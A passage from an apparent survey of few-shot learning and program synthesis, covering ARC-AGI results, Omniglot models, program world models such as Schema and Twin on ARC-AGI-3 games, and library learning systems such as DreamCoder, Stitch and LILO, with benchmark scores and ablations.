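ARC-AGI has largely replaced Omniglot as the test of learning from a few examples. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and a harder one, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to six. In each pair, a rule such as "remove everything except the largest shape" turns the first grid into the second. The rule is different in every puzzle, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

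The puzzles suit program synthesis well because a system can run any candidate rule on the example pairs and reject it if one cell is wrong. But a small network can do surprisingly well without writing a program. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network trained only on ARC data, with 75 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Cognizant started with an evolutionary search for the right output grid, but the search worked less well than hoped, and the network meant to supply its candidates turned out to be the better approach.

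The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with two guesses per puzzle. Training it and producing all the answers took a little over four hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. A faster version took 17 minutes and solved about 44%. Combining eight networks raised the score to about 80%. On ARC-AGI-2, a single network solved only about 17%, and eight combined solved about 22%.

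People built a lot of knowledge about the puzzles into this small network. It receives the row and column of every cell, so it doesn't have to learn that the grid has two dimensions. Cognizant recoloured, rotated, reflected and resized the training puzzles, which teaches the network that the rule usually still holds after these changes. Simple checks remove answers that break a pattern found in all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the two grids. Training the network to predict four cells ahead instead of one raised its score from about 70% to 76%.

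The company tested the network itself, on public puzzles, so the results need independent confirmation. The network also trained on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, though not on the answers. That is within the spirit of the test, since a solver is meant to learn from those pairs, but it leaves open how well the network would do on a new puzzle without another round of training.

Cognizant compares its score with those of much larger reasoning models, but the best general models now score much higher. On ARC-AGI-1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5%, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, gives 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle.

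At that price, the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set would cost about $208. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, Cognizant's run costs about $12, including training the network from scratch. The $208 excludes the far greater cost of training Gemini, although Google can spread that cost over all of Gemini's other uses.

### What each side spends

On both benchmarks, every system gets the same few examples of the new task. The differences are in what it had beforehand.

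| System | Examples of the new task | Background data | Structure that people built in | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 1 drawing | 964 characters (or about 146), with pen recordings | Strokes, ways of joining them, ink | A search for each image |
| Polis and Ilin | 1 drawing | 964 characters, images only | Shapes count the same anywhere; images are compared part by part | Training once, then a quick comparison for each pair of images |
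| Zou and Kurtz | 1 drawing | None, apart from tuning | Blobs of ink, a measure of overlap | A small model for each drawing |
| Cognizant | Usually 2 to 6 pairs of grids | ARC puzzles and altered copies | Rows and columns, allowed changes, simple checks | About 4 hours on one processor |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Usually 2 to 6 pairs of grids | A huge general training set | Not designed around grids | $0.52 per puzzle, plus training |

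Program learning needs no fewer examples of a new task than a network that has already had suitable training, but BPL did need much less background data. With only five alphabets, or about 146 characters, BPL's error rate is about 4%. Polis and Ilin's network has an error rate of 21% with the same alphabets, although it beats BPL when both have 30.

Researchers can close most of that gap without collecting new drawings. When Polis and Ilin added copies of the characters turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and treated each as a new character, the network's error rate on five alphabets fell from 21% to 4.9%. They supplied one piece of knowledge, that a rotated character works well as an extra character to train on, and it improved recognition nearly as much as BPL's whole model of drawing did.

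This makes it hard to say how much "data" a method uses. The network trains on all four characters in each rotated set, but three of them come from a person's idea about handwriting rather than from observation. Cognizant's recoloured grids and the invented tables that train a prior-data fitted network also come from people's ideas. A fair comparison would have to count these ideas alongside BPL's strokes, and there is no agreed unit for doing so.

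The structure built into BPL also suits far fewer kinds of problem than the attention mechanism in Polis and Ilin's network, which works on text and sound as well as images. A model of pen strokes is no use for monthly airline passenger numbers, and the basic patterns in AutoGP are no use for handwriting, so people have to redo the design work for each kind of problem. Needing 800 fewer background characters may not reduce the total effort if an expert has to spend several months designing the system.

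However, a program can recognize characters well with only some simple structure. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) splits each character into strokes, fits a smooth curve to each stroke, and picks the character whose curves are closest. It has no equivalent of BPL's probabilistic model of drawing, yet it was right 92.25% of the time on 20-way recognition. By that measure, knowing that characters are made of strokes accounts for most of BPL's recognition accuracy, though the full program matters more for drawing.

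### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in this kind of structure is Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building their own knowledge into their systems. This helped in the short run, but general methods based on search and learning overtook those systems as computing got cheaper. On this view, building strokes into BPL also helps at first but will eventually hinder progress.

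Several later results fit Sutton's argument. A fairly general network beat BPL at recognition with the same background alphabets. General-purpose models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, scoring about 20 points higher than a small network designed around the puzzles. Even Feinman and Lake, who come from the Bayesian side, object that rigid assumptions cause errors when they are wrong. They replaced several of BPL's handwritten parts with learned ones and accepted a somewhat higher error rate (5.7% instead of 3.3%) to get more realistic new characters.

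*The Omniglot challenge* made the case for structure the same year, though not as a direct answer to Sutton. Lake and colleagues argue that people never learn a new character from scratch, so a machine that does isn't a fair model of them. Few people ever learn 30 alphabets, let alone 30 alphabets and their rotations. The paper describes BPL's assumptions as "controversial but so far necessary" for learning from so little background experience.

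The word "necessary" no longer looks right for recognition, since rotated characters helped Polis and Ilin's network. The argument holds up better for the full set of five tasks. Successful networks also contain plenty of structure. People used their knowledge of images to design convolution, which assumes that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Sutton's opponents can reasonably say that the real choice is between general and specific assumptions.

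The two sides are partly answering different questions. Sutton's argument is about what happens as computation grows, and it is persuasive where more computation can produce more experience, as when a program plays millions of games of chess against itself. But more computation can't speed up the collection of some data. The airline series gains one observation a month however many processors are available, and the person tidying a spreadsheet will lose patience after correcting two or three names.

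Computation can still help in those cases, either by searching through more programs or by training a network on data generated from a prior. Both methods still depend on a person's assumptions. The search returns programs such as "linear × periodic" or "keep the last word", which the user can read and correct. The network returns only a prediction, so a user who suspects that it has learned "keep the second word" has to test it on a name with more than two words, such as "John von Neumann".

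## Can it work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment?

In most of the tasks so far, the examples came from someone else: a user corrected a name, or an airline reported another month of passengers. A player in an unfamiliar video game has to produce its own examples by pressing buttons and watching what happens. It also has to act on what it learns, because the point is to win. One way to do both is to write a *program world model*, a program that predicts what the environment will do next, and to work in a loop:

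1. Try an action.
2. Record the situation, the action and the result.
3. Write a program that predicts every result recorded so far.
4. Search inside the program for a series of actions that should reach the goal.
5. Carry out those actions in the real game, comparing each result with the prediction.
6. If a prediction fails, stop, repair the program and plan again.

The search in step 4 uses no real moves, so the system can try thousands of plans before it commits to one. In small games that involve no chance, the best systems built this way now need fewer moves than a person playing for the first time. Most of them keep a single program instead of a weighted set, so they aren't strictly Bayesian.

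### One large program or many small ones

Before today's language models, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built a system that learned explicit theories of the objects in a game, how they interact and what ends the game, and used those theories to explore and plan (*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, 2021). WorldCoder, built by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis in 2024, uses a language model to write the theory as Python functions that predict the next state and the reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes planning efficient, because running the functions doesn't require any calls to the language model. WorldCoder can also adapt to a new environment by editing its old code, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026).

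WorldCoder struggles beyond simple grid worlds, and *PoE-World* (2025) attributes this to WorldCoder's search for one large program that describes everything. Suppose a game has 20 rules and the language model gets any one of them right one time in ten. It would almost never get all 20 right in the same program. If the system can keep each correct rule it finds, it should need about 200 attempts at single rules on average.

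PoE-World therefore combines many small programs. Each one gives probabilities for what will happen next, and the system multiplies these and rescales the products so they add up to 1. If two programs each give an enemy an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of moving right, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, or about 94% and 6% after rescaling. A program that gives both directions 50% doesn't change the result, so a rule about ladders can avoid affecting a prediction about enemies by giving each direction the same probability.

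PoE-World's predictions are probabilities, so it can model random events. The paper also extends it to games that hide some information. PoE-World learned a model of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from a brief demonstration, and the model was accurate enough to plan with. However, these probabilities describe what might happen next according to one model of the game, rather than a posterior over different models.

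### Schema on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released a test of this kind of learning in March 2026. The earlier ARC puzzles gave the solver pairs of grids, whereas the new version consists of games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that the player gets no instructions and is not told the objective. Each public game has six to ten levels, which combine the same mechanics in harder and harder ways.

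*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. If a first-time human player needs *h* actions for a level and the system needs *a*, the level scores (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1.15. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Reasoning, writing code and searching inside a program don't count as actions. Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game the weights run from 1 to 6, so a system that fails only the last level can score at most 15/21, or 71%.

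Schema is a *harness*, meaning the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and checks. The model's own weights never change. Schema gives it a permanent folder for its program and notes, along with tools for four operations:

1. *Hypothesise.* The language model writes a program that turns the coloured cells into objects and predicts what each action will do to them.
2. *Certify.* The harness runs the program on the full history of recorded actions and lists every prediction that was wrong.
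3. *Plan.* The language model chooses a target, and the harness searches inside the program for actions that reach it. The target can be the end of the level, or a situation that would test a doubtful rule.
4. *Act with verification.* The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it drops the rest of the plan and returns control to the language model.

In the game LS20, the player carries a symbol to a goal that it must match in shape and colour. On the third level, the program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue, so the program explained only 138 of the 139 recorded actions. The language model added a rule for the object that changes colours, and a second replay confirmed that the new program explained all 139. On the same level, a search inside the program found a 15-step route to the goal after examining 795 distinct situations.

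Zeng and colleagues ran Schema on all 25 public games with three language models, testing one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. They compared it with each model's ordinary coding harness, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. (This Codex is a coding tool, not the older model of the same name that Ellis used.)

| Language model | Ordinary coding harness | Schema | Games finished with Schema |
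|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |

With Fable 5, Schema finished all 183 levels in about 54 actions per level, compared with 94 for the human players. Coding tools in general account for part of this result. The same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in ARC Prize's basic harness, which offers no tools, so a place to keep notes and run code produced a large gain even without Schema.

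### Which parts of Schema matter?

To find out, Zeng and colleagues removed one part at a time. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten games that had taken people the most actions.

| Version | Score on the ten hardest games |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Without certification | 62.3% |
| Without planning tools | 59.2% |
| Prose in place of a program | 58.8% |
| Without step-by-step verification | 52.4% |

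Verification made the largest difference. On another level of LS20, the player has to refuel at stations that work only once. The version without verification planned 43 actions on the assumption that stations were reusable. The first action showed that a station disappears after use, but the system carried out the other 42 anyway and ran out of energy.

Replacing the program with prose made it harder to work out exact arrangements. In a game about fitting pieces together, the prose version kept going back over how the connectors worked and took 1,219 actions to finish one level, while the program version listed the possible arrangements and took 279. But a program isn't enough by itself. Without the planning tools, the language model started a later level of LS20 with a program that matched all 252 recorded actions, but it worked out its route by hand and needed 233 actions instead of 65.

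Certification guards against repairs that break something else. To fix a problem on the third level of a game about mirrors, the version without certification changed how the program identified the selected piece. The new program correctly predicted only one of 16 recorded actions from the first level, while the old program had predicted all 16.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because scores apparently vary a lot from run to run. With the same language model, the full system averaged 84.8% on these ten games in the main experiment, 12 points higher than in the ablation. The ablation's limit of 2,000 actions per game doesn't explain the gap, because in the main experiment the system cleared no levels in these games after its first 1,000 actions. Removing certification lowered the score by only 10.6 points, which is less than the gap between the full system's two scores. All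 four removals lowered the score, so each part probably helps, but the ranking of their effects could easily change in another run.

### Twin and the problem of the goal

Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Twin*, describe a very similar system, and call an earlier release of Schema the closest design to their own. In Schema, the language model decides when to check its program. Twin's harness blocks every real move until the program reproduces all the moves recorded so far. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the score on the public games from 61.1% in plain Codex to 93.3%, and Twin finished 23 of the 25. (Its scores for the two unfinished games are slightly above the maximum that the scoring rule allows. Correcting them would lower the average by about 0.6 points.)

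Skoutnev and colleagues found that the rules of a game were easier to learn than its goal, because every action provides evidence about the rules, but only finishing a level shows what counts as winning. When Twin has a program that fits its observations but no goal, it searches inside the program for situations that look like progress, such as one where a colour disappears. The language model turns the most promising of these into a proposed goal, and Twin tries to reach it. The goal is confirmed if the level ends, and permanently ruled out if Twin reaches exactly the predicted situation and the level continues. The first proposal was correct on 156 of the 179 levels that Twin finished.

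They also tested how well the finished programs had learned the rules by having each one predict the results of moves that Twin had never tried in situations from that program's own game. The programs reproduced 99.4% of the recorded moves but got only 70.1% of the untried ones exactly right. The test is strict, since one wrong cell out of 4,096 counts as a failure, and in one game most of the errors were in a progress bar. Still, the program for the game WA30 reproduced 712 of 713 recorded moves but got only 9.9% of untried moves right. Twin scored 100% on WA30 anyway because it needed correct predictions only along the route it took.

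Twin uses a lot of computation to save moves. It processed 2.6 billion tokens over 91 hours, about 224,000 for each real move, although nearly all of these came from rereading stored context. Plain Codex processed 1.06 billion tokens and made almost twice as many moves. The benchmark's score leaves out this computation, so a high score shows that a system needs little experience but not how much it has to compute.

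### Why the scores don't line up

These figures and the scores that ARC Prize publishes are not directly comparable, because they come from different games and different harnesses. The table below shows some of ARC Prize's results, as listed by Zeng and colleagues, beside the two teams' own.

| Model and harness | Games | Who reports it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic harness | 55 semi-private | ARC Prize | 7.8% |
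| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic harness | 25 public | ARC Prize | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema (extra-high effort) | 25 public | Zeng and colleagues | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Twin | 25 public | Skoutnev and colleagues | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, basic harness | 55 semi-private | ARC Prize | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, basic harness | 55 semi-private | ARC Prize | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider-adapter harness | 55 semi-private | ARC Prize | 99.9% |

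The first two rows differ only in the choice of games, which changes the score from 7.8% to 13.3%. Skoutnev and colleagues open their paper by comparing Twin's 93.3% with the 7.8%, which was measured on the hidden games, but 13.3% would be the fairer baseline.

People who build a harness can also study the public games while they work on it. ARC Prize keeps the 55 semi-private games for its own tests and another 55 for a competition. Zeng and colleagues chose language models whose training data ended before the public games came out, so that data probably contained nothing about them. But some design choices could still happen to suit those 25 games. Both teams ran and scored their own systems, and neither reports a result on the hidden games.

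Scores also depend on the harness. Skoutnev and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and condense its older history. Those two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without a world model. GPT-6 Astra's two results on the same hidden games differ by 37 points. The 99.9% result also means Schema isn't the only way to reach a nearly perfect score.

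Schema and Twin can be compared more directly with each other because both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort on the public games. Schema scored 91.8% and Twin 93.3%. Their scores for plain Codex differ by more than that (57.4% and 61.1%), so there is little reason to call either system better. Both teams found a gain of more than 30 points over plain Codex, which is the more reliable result.

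### What a single program leaves out

Schema and Twin each look for one program that fits everything recorded so far. A program's likelihood is 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. Schema allows small exceptions, and its final program for the mirror game explained 267 of 268 actions. The language model serves as the proposal distribution, and also as an informal prior because it tends to suggest plausible rules first. Neither system weighs the other programs that would fit.

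One game in DiG-bench, a set of text games on which Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema, is a good example of what this can hide. The player has to discover which strings of the letters a, b, c and d follow a hidden rule. It can test strings without penalty, but then takes an eight-question quiz and loses a life for each wrong answer. Schema, running GPT-6 Astra, first guessed that accepted strings end in "a", then that they start and end in "a", and finally that they contain more a's than b's. The last rule fitted all twelve of its tests, and Schema used it to answer every quiz question correctly.

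But another rule fits the same twelve tests: the string contains an "a", and the numbers of a's and b's are different. The two rules give different answers for "abb", which Schema never tried. If the second rule had been correct, Schema would have got two quiz questions wrong. The second rule is longer, so a sensible prior would favour the first. If it did so by 8 to 1, a system that kept both rules would have calculated a one in nine chance of losing lives, and testing "abb" would have shown which rule was right without penalty. With only one program, Schema could not calculate that risk or the expected information gain from another test, so any doubt had to come from the language model's own reasoning.

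In practice that reasoning was usually good enough. Over three runs at medium effort, Schema won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public DiG-bench games, compared with 8.7 for the basic harness. At maximum effort the averages were 20.3 and 18.0. (The paper's headline figure of 100% comes from a single run.)

Checking each step can also make up for the lack of a posterior when mistakes carry a small penalty. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, only 29% of Twin's predictions were exactly right while it was playing, but it still scored 100%, because each mistake lost it at most one move and showed what to repair. This works less well when the first mistake carries a large penalty. Twin's worst game has a hidden countdown on its fourth level, so every guess about the right order of actions used up a real attempt. Twin took 647 actions there without finishing, while plain Codex got further by trial and error.

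Noise is a more basic problem. If 1% of the results in a game are random, even a program with exactly the right rules has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of reproducing 1,000 recorded moves. Twin's harness would keep blocking every move until the language model wrote the random results into the program as special cases, which would make the program's later predictions worse. A probabilistic program would give those results a low probability, so play could continue. Skoutnev and colleagues acknowledge that Twin assumes a deterministic world, and leave a probabilistic version to future work.

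Hidden information causes different problems depending on what is hidden. In one game, the screen shows less than half of the map at a time. Twin finished it by using one move to look at each new place and storing what the screen showed, which works because the map never changes. Twin can't do this for a quantity that changes and never appears on the screen. Schema's programs can carry information forward from earlier moves, so they can keep count of such a quantity, but the language model has to infer that there is something to count.

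*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) deals with text environments where some information is hidden, such as the contents of a closed kitchen drawer or the answer in Wordle. Its programs keep an explicit record of what the hidden situation might be, predict how an action will change that situation, and correct the record after each observation. For Wordle, the record could be a list of the words that are still possible. Bai and colleagues stress that many programs can reproduce the same recorded episodes but make different predictions on new ones, because some have only memorised the recordings. They therefore accept a repair to a program only if it improves predictions on recorded episodes they had set aside. An agent that used these programs to look one step ahead succeeded 76.4% of the time on average across seven environments.

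PatchWorld still produces deterministic programs and keeps only one. *Code World Model* (2026) mentions an alternative by Curtis and colleagues, who use a language model to help infer probabilistic programs for environments that the agent can only partly observe. But according to Bai and colleagues, that system learns from records that include the hidden states, which a player in an unfamiliar game doesn't have.

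### Beyond small games

Schema has also worked in MazeBench, a much larger environment than the ARC games, with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems. Using GPT-6 Astra, Schema collected 33 gems in 36 hours, slightly above the median of 29 for the 50 leading human players, though the best of them found 80. After 20,673 actions it had 30 gems, while the same language model in Codex had 23. Early on, Schema learned that the player slides across ice until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Nearly 25,000 actions later, it used its code for that rule to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and every step went as predicted. This was a single run, and the world is still divided into exact squares.

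Fast games are harder. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21. WorldCoder scored −19 and PoE-World scored −17, even though PoE-World also had a human demonstration to learn from. Their own system scored +18. Its language model writes a controller, a program that chooses each action directly from the objects' positions, without predicting the whole game. One revision made the paddle aim for where the ball would be in five steps, and the score rose from −8 to +18. Other software had already turned each image into a list of objects, so these results don't show that a system can learn such rules from raw video.

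Speed is part of the reason, since WorldCoder took 46 milliseconds to plan each action and the controller took about a hundredth of a millisecond. A better world model wouldn't always help. On six of ten simulated movement tasks, the controllers also outscored a planner that had the true simulator, which suggests that the difficulty lay in searching for a good plan.

In some practical cases, the environment is software and an agent can read its rules in the source code instead of inferring them. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the source code of its environment and let it write controllers from that. These matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less practice. Because the agent didn't have to infer the rules, the result is only weak evidence about how well it would do in an unfamiliar environment.

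In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey models of websites, command lines, software tools and conversations. They argue that models written as code work best where the rules are precise enough to execute. They list executable models of physical, digital and abstract environments, but none of social ones, where the model would have to predict what a person will say or want next.

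## Can the system extend its own programming language?

AutoGP can rewrite its model of airline passengers whenever new data arrive, but it always builds the model from the same five basic patterns. A system with *library learning* can add to its own language. It finds code that recurs in the programs it has written, turns that code into named routines, and uses the routines in later programs. This can greatly increase the number of problems it solves, mainly because the routines make solutions shorter and therefore easier to find.

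### Why a fixed language limits the search

Suppose a language has 10 primitives (built-in operations and values), and the shortest solution to a problem is 12 symbols long. There are 10^12 possible strings of that length. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about 12 days.

Now suppose the system has learned three routines from easier problems, and the solution takes only 4 symbols when written with them. The language has 13 symbols, so there are 13^4 = 28,561 candidates. The computer can test them in about 0.03 seconds.

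The routines slow the system down on problems where they don't help. If another solution still takes 12 symbols, there are now 13^12 candidates, and the search takes 23 times as long as before. But a library can become quite large before it cancels the benefit in the first case. With 1,000 symbols to choose from, there are 10^12 candidates for a 4-symbol solution, the same number as at the start.

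The system also needs fewer examples to learn a shorter program. If all symbols are equally probable, the prior of the solution rises from 1 in 10^12 to 1 in 28,561. Under the Occam bound, with δ at 0.05, the system needs fewer than half as many examples for the same guarantee. It must have learned the routines from other problems, though, because the bound requires a prior fixed before the examples arrived.

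### How EC2 builds a library

EC2, presented in 2018, was an early system that learned a library and a search strategy together. Ellis, Morales and colleagues, in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, describe a cycle of three steps:

1. *Explore.* The system tries programs in order of probability and keeps those that solve one of its training tasks.
2. *Compress.* It looks for code that recurs across the solutions and adds a routine if that makes the whole collection more probable.
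3. *Compile.* It trains a neural network to look at a task's examples and predict which routines the solution will use.

The network learns from the tasks the system has solved and from imaginary ones. To make an imaginary task, the system writes a random program in its current language and runs it to produce examples. As the library grows, these programs become more like the solutions to real tasks.

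EC2 is only partly Bayesian. It keeps several programs for each task and adds up their probabilities, but it keeps only one library.

In one experiment, EC2 practised on 109 automatically generated text-editing tasks with four examples each. Ellis and colleagues then tested it on 108 problems from a program synthesis competition, none of which it had trained on. It solved 3.7% of them before any learning and 74.1% afterwards, and the average time per solved problem fell from 235 seconds to 29.

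They also removed parts of the system and tested it on unseen problems about lists, text editing, and finding formulas for curves.

| Version | Lists | Text editing | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EC2 | 94% | 74% | 84% |
| Learns routines, no network | 79% | 43% | 75% |
| Trains a network, no new routines | 35% | 33% | 38% |
| Learns only how often to use each primitive | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| No learning | 37% | 4% | 37% |

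New routines account for only part of the improvement. On list tasks, the system's score rose from 37% to 62% just from learning which of its existing primitives were most useful. That didn't work for text editing, where the solutions were too long to find without new routines. The network helped most when it had a library to use.

### When is a routine worth adding?

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, developed EC2 into a system that could find less obvious patterns. DreamCoder looks for the library that maximises:

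P(library) × ∏ [P(examples | program) × P(program | library)]

The ∏ means we multiply one term for each task. A large library has a low prior, but it can raise the other terms by making the programs shorter. The system may rewrite each program to suit the library, as long as the program still does the same thing.

*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) shows the trade-off with a small example. Each of the three programs in the table contains "3 plus something times something", so the system could add the routine f(a, b) = 3 + a × b. The table counts each number, name and operation as one symbol.

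| Original program | Symbols | With the new routine | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + (2 + 4) × 2 | 7 | f(2 + 4, 2) | 5 |
| map(3 + 4 × (3 + x), list) | 9 | map(f(4, 3 + x), list) | 7 |
| 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)) | 9 | 2 × f(x, 2 + 1) | 7 |
| Definition of f | – | 3 + a × b | 5 |
| Total | 25 | | 24 |

Each use of the routine saves two symbols, and the definition takes five. Three uses therefore shorten the collection by one symbol. With only two uses, the collection would get longer, so the routine wouldn't be worth adding.

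Programs can share an idea even if their code looks different. Suppose DreamCoder has written one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Both apply an operation to each item, but this is hard to see when the code uses basic recursion. DreamCoder searches about 10^14 ways to rewrite the programs, using a compact representation to avoid listing them all. It finds the shared part and adds it to its language as a routine that programmers call "map".

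This rewriting takes a lot of time and memory. Stitch, built by Bowers and colleagues, avoids most of it by constructing routines directly. It might start with "3 + ?" and find every place this pattern matches. Filling in the question mark can't add matches. When the matching code totals 40 symbols, no completed version can save more than 40. Stitch can then drop the pattern if it already has a routine that saves 50.

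On programs from DreamCoder's own experiments, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, and its libraries usually compressed the programs at least as well. Bowers and colleagues then tested both systems on eight collections of 250 longer programs for technical drawings and block towers. DreamCoder couldn't find any routines, even with hours of computation and 256 GB of memory. Stitch learned up to ten routines from 80% of each collection and used them to make the other 20% 2.55 to 11.57 times shorter on average, depending on the collection.

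The reduction was almost as large as on the programs Stitch had learned from, so the routines generalized. But the designers of the collections had deliberately included repeated structure, and Stitch was compressing finished programs, which is easier than solving new problems.

Stitch also misses patterns that depend on rewriting, such as the doubling shared by 2 × 8 and 7 × 2. When Bowers and colleagues added one round of DreamCoder's rewriting to a prototype of Stitch, the prototype recovered five standard list routines, including map, in 51 minutes, while DreamCoder took 63 hours.

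### What DreamCoder learned

DreamCoder searches for solutions in a phase called "waking", followed by two kinds of "sleep". In *abstraction* it updates the library, and in *dreaming* it trains the network on an equal mix of solved and imaginary tasks. Ellis and colleagues explain that it needs both because search time is roughly breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step and depth is the length of the program. In the example at the start of this section, the library cut the depth from 12 to 4 but raised the breadth from 10 to 13. If a network could narrow the 13 choices to 5, only 5^4 = 625 candidates would remain.

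DreamCoder practised on 109 list problems and built about 20 routines, many of which used earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, then find the largest number, then find the *n*th largest. Finally, it sorted a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written with the original primitives, the same program makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

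DreamCoder did slightly better than EC2 on the text-editing competition, solving 79.6% of the problems with ten minutes for each. With the competition's limit of an hour and eight processors, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best system in the competition. That system had a different handmade set of primitives for each problem, while DreamCoder used one library for all of them.

The library and network together made the largest difference in drawing pictures and building block towers. DreamCoder solved nearly all the unseen tasks, while none of the alternatives solved more than 60%. One alternative, a plain search, had 24 hours per task, so lack of computing time doesn't explain its lower score. DreamCoder's training typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

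In a physics demonstration, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general list-handling routines, and received numerical data generated from 60 laws and identities. After eight cycles, it had learned 93% of them. It had also built routines for vectors and a template for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force. However, the 93% refers to laws in the training set, which the researchers had taken from "cheat sheets" for physics exams. Physicists had therefore already done the hard work of finding laws with a common mathematical form.

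### Libraries for language models

DreamCoder spends much of its time rediscovering what programmers already know. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's Codex model to propose programs from English descriptions of the tasks. It also runs a conventional search and uses Stitch to extract routines from the solutions. Another language model then names and describes each routine.

Codex has learned which letters are vowels, so it can write "a or e or i or o or u" without searching through the 26^5 (about 12 million) five-letter combinations. Stitch can turn this expression into a routine that the conventional search can then use in one step.

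Grand and colleagues tested several versions of the system on text editing, answering questions about scenes of coloured objects, and drawing. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks each version solved over three runs.

| Version | Text editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model, unnamed routines | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
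| Language model, named routines | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Full LILO | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

Adding routines with labels like "fn_42" made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. Giving the routines useful names recovered some of the lost performance in text editing and scenes, but the model still did no better than it had without a library.

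Full LILO has the highest average in every column, but the fairest comparison is with the version that uses the same search without a library. LILO leads that version by less than one percentage point in text editing and scenes. It leads by 11 points in drawing, but that could easily be chance, because LILO's drawing scores had a standard deviation of 22 points across runs.

The libraries were much more useful to the conventional search. Grand and colleagues froze LILO's final libraries and tested them without a language model or any English descriptions. Replacing the original primitives with these libraries raised the share of tasks solved from 22.0% to 64.3% for text editing, from 29.1% to 92.6% for scenes, and from 0.9% to 41.1% for drawing. This is good evidence that the routines help with new tasks, because the search had the same time limit and only its language changed.

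### Do the systems reuse what they learn?

A system can improve while rarely reusing the library it builds. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two mathematical systems whose higher accuracy had been credited to libraries built with language models. LEGO-Prover collects lemmas, small proven results that can help prove larger ones, and TroVE collects Python functions. Both systems very rarely reused what they stored. Follow-up experiments suggested that most of the improvement came from correcting failed attempts and from comparing several answers to the same problem.

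Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, looked more closely at LEGO-Prover. They found no evidence that it reused lemmas directly, and some evidence that it didn't adapt them to new proofs either. They argue that researchers should give the comparison system as much computation as the system being tested, since extra attempts alone can raise a score.

TheoryCoder-2, an agent for simple games, gives clearer evidence of reuse. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes how it plans at two levels. The upper level uses abstract actions such as "unlock", each with a list of what must be true before it and what will be true after it. The lower level searches a world model written in Python for the moves that carry out each action. People had to write the abstract actions for the original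 TheoryCoder, but TheoryCoder-2 uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write them and keeps them for later games.

In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks, the agent spent about 8,600 tokens on a level that required picking up a key and 33,100 on one that required unlocking a door. It then needed only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens for each of three larger levels that combined these skills. A version that started every level with an empty library used about 45,000 tokens on each of the three. (Schema's costs followed a similar pattern in DiG-bench, where Zeng and colleagues found that it spent more than the basic harness on early levels and less on levels 9 to 14.)

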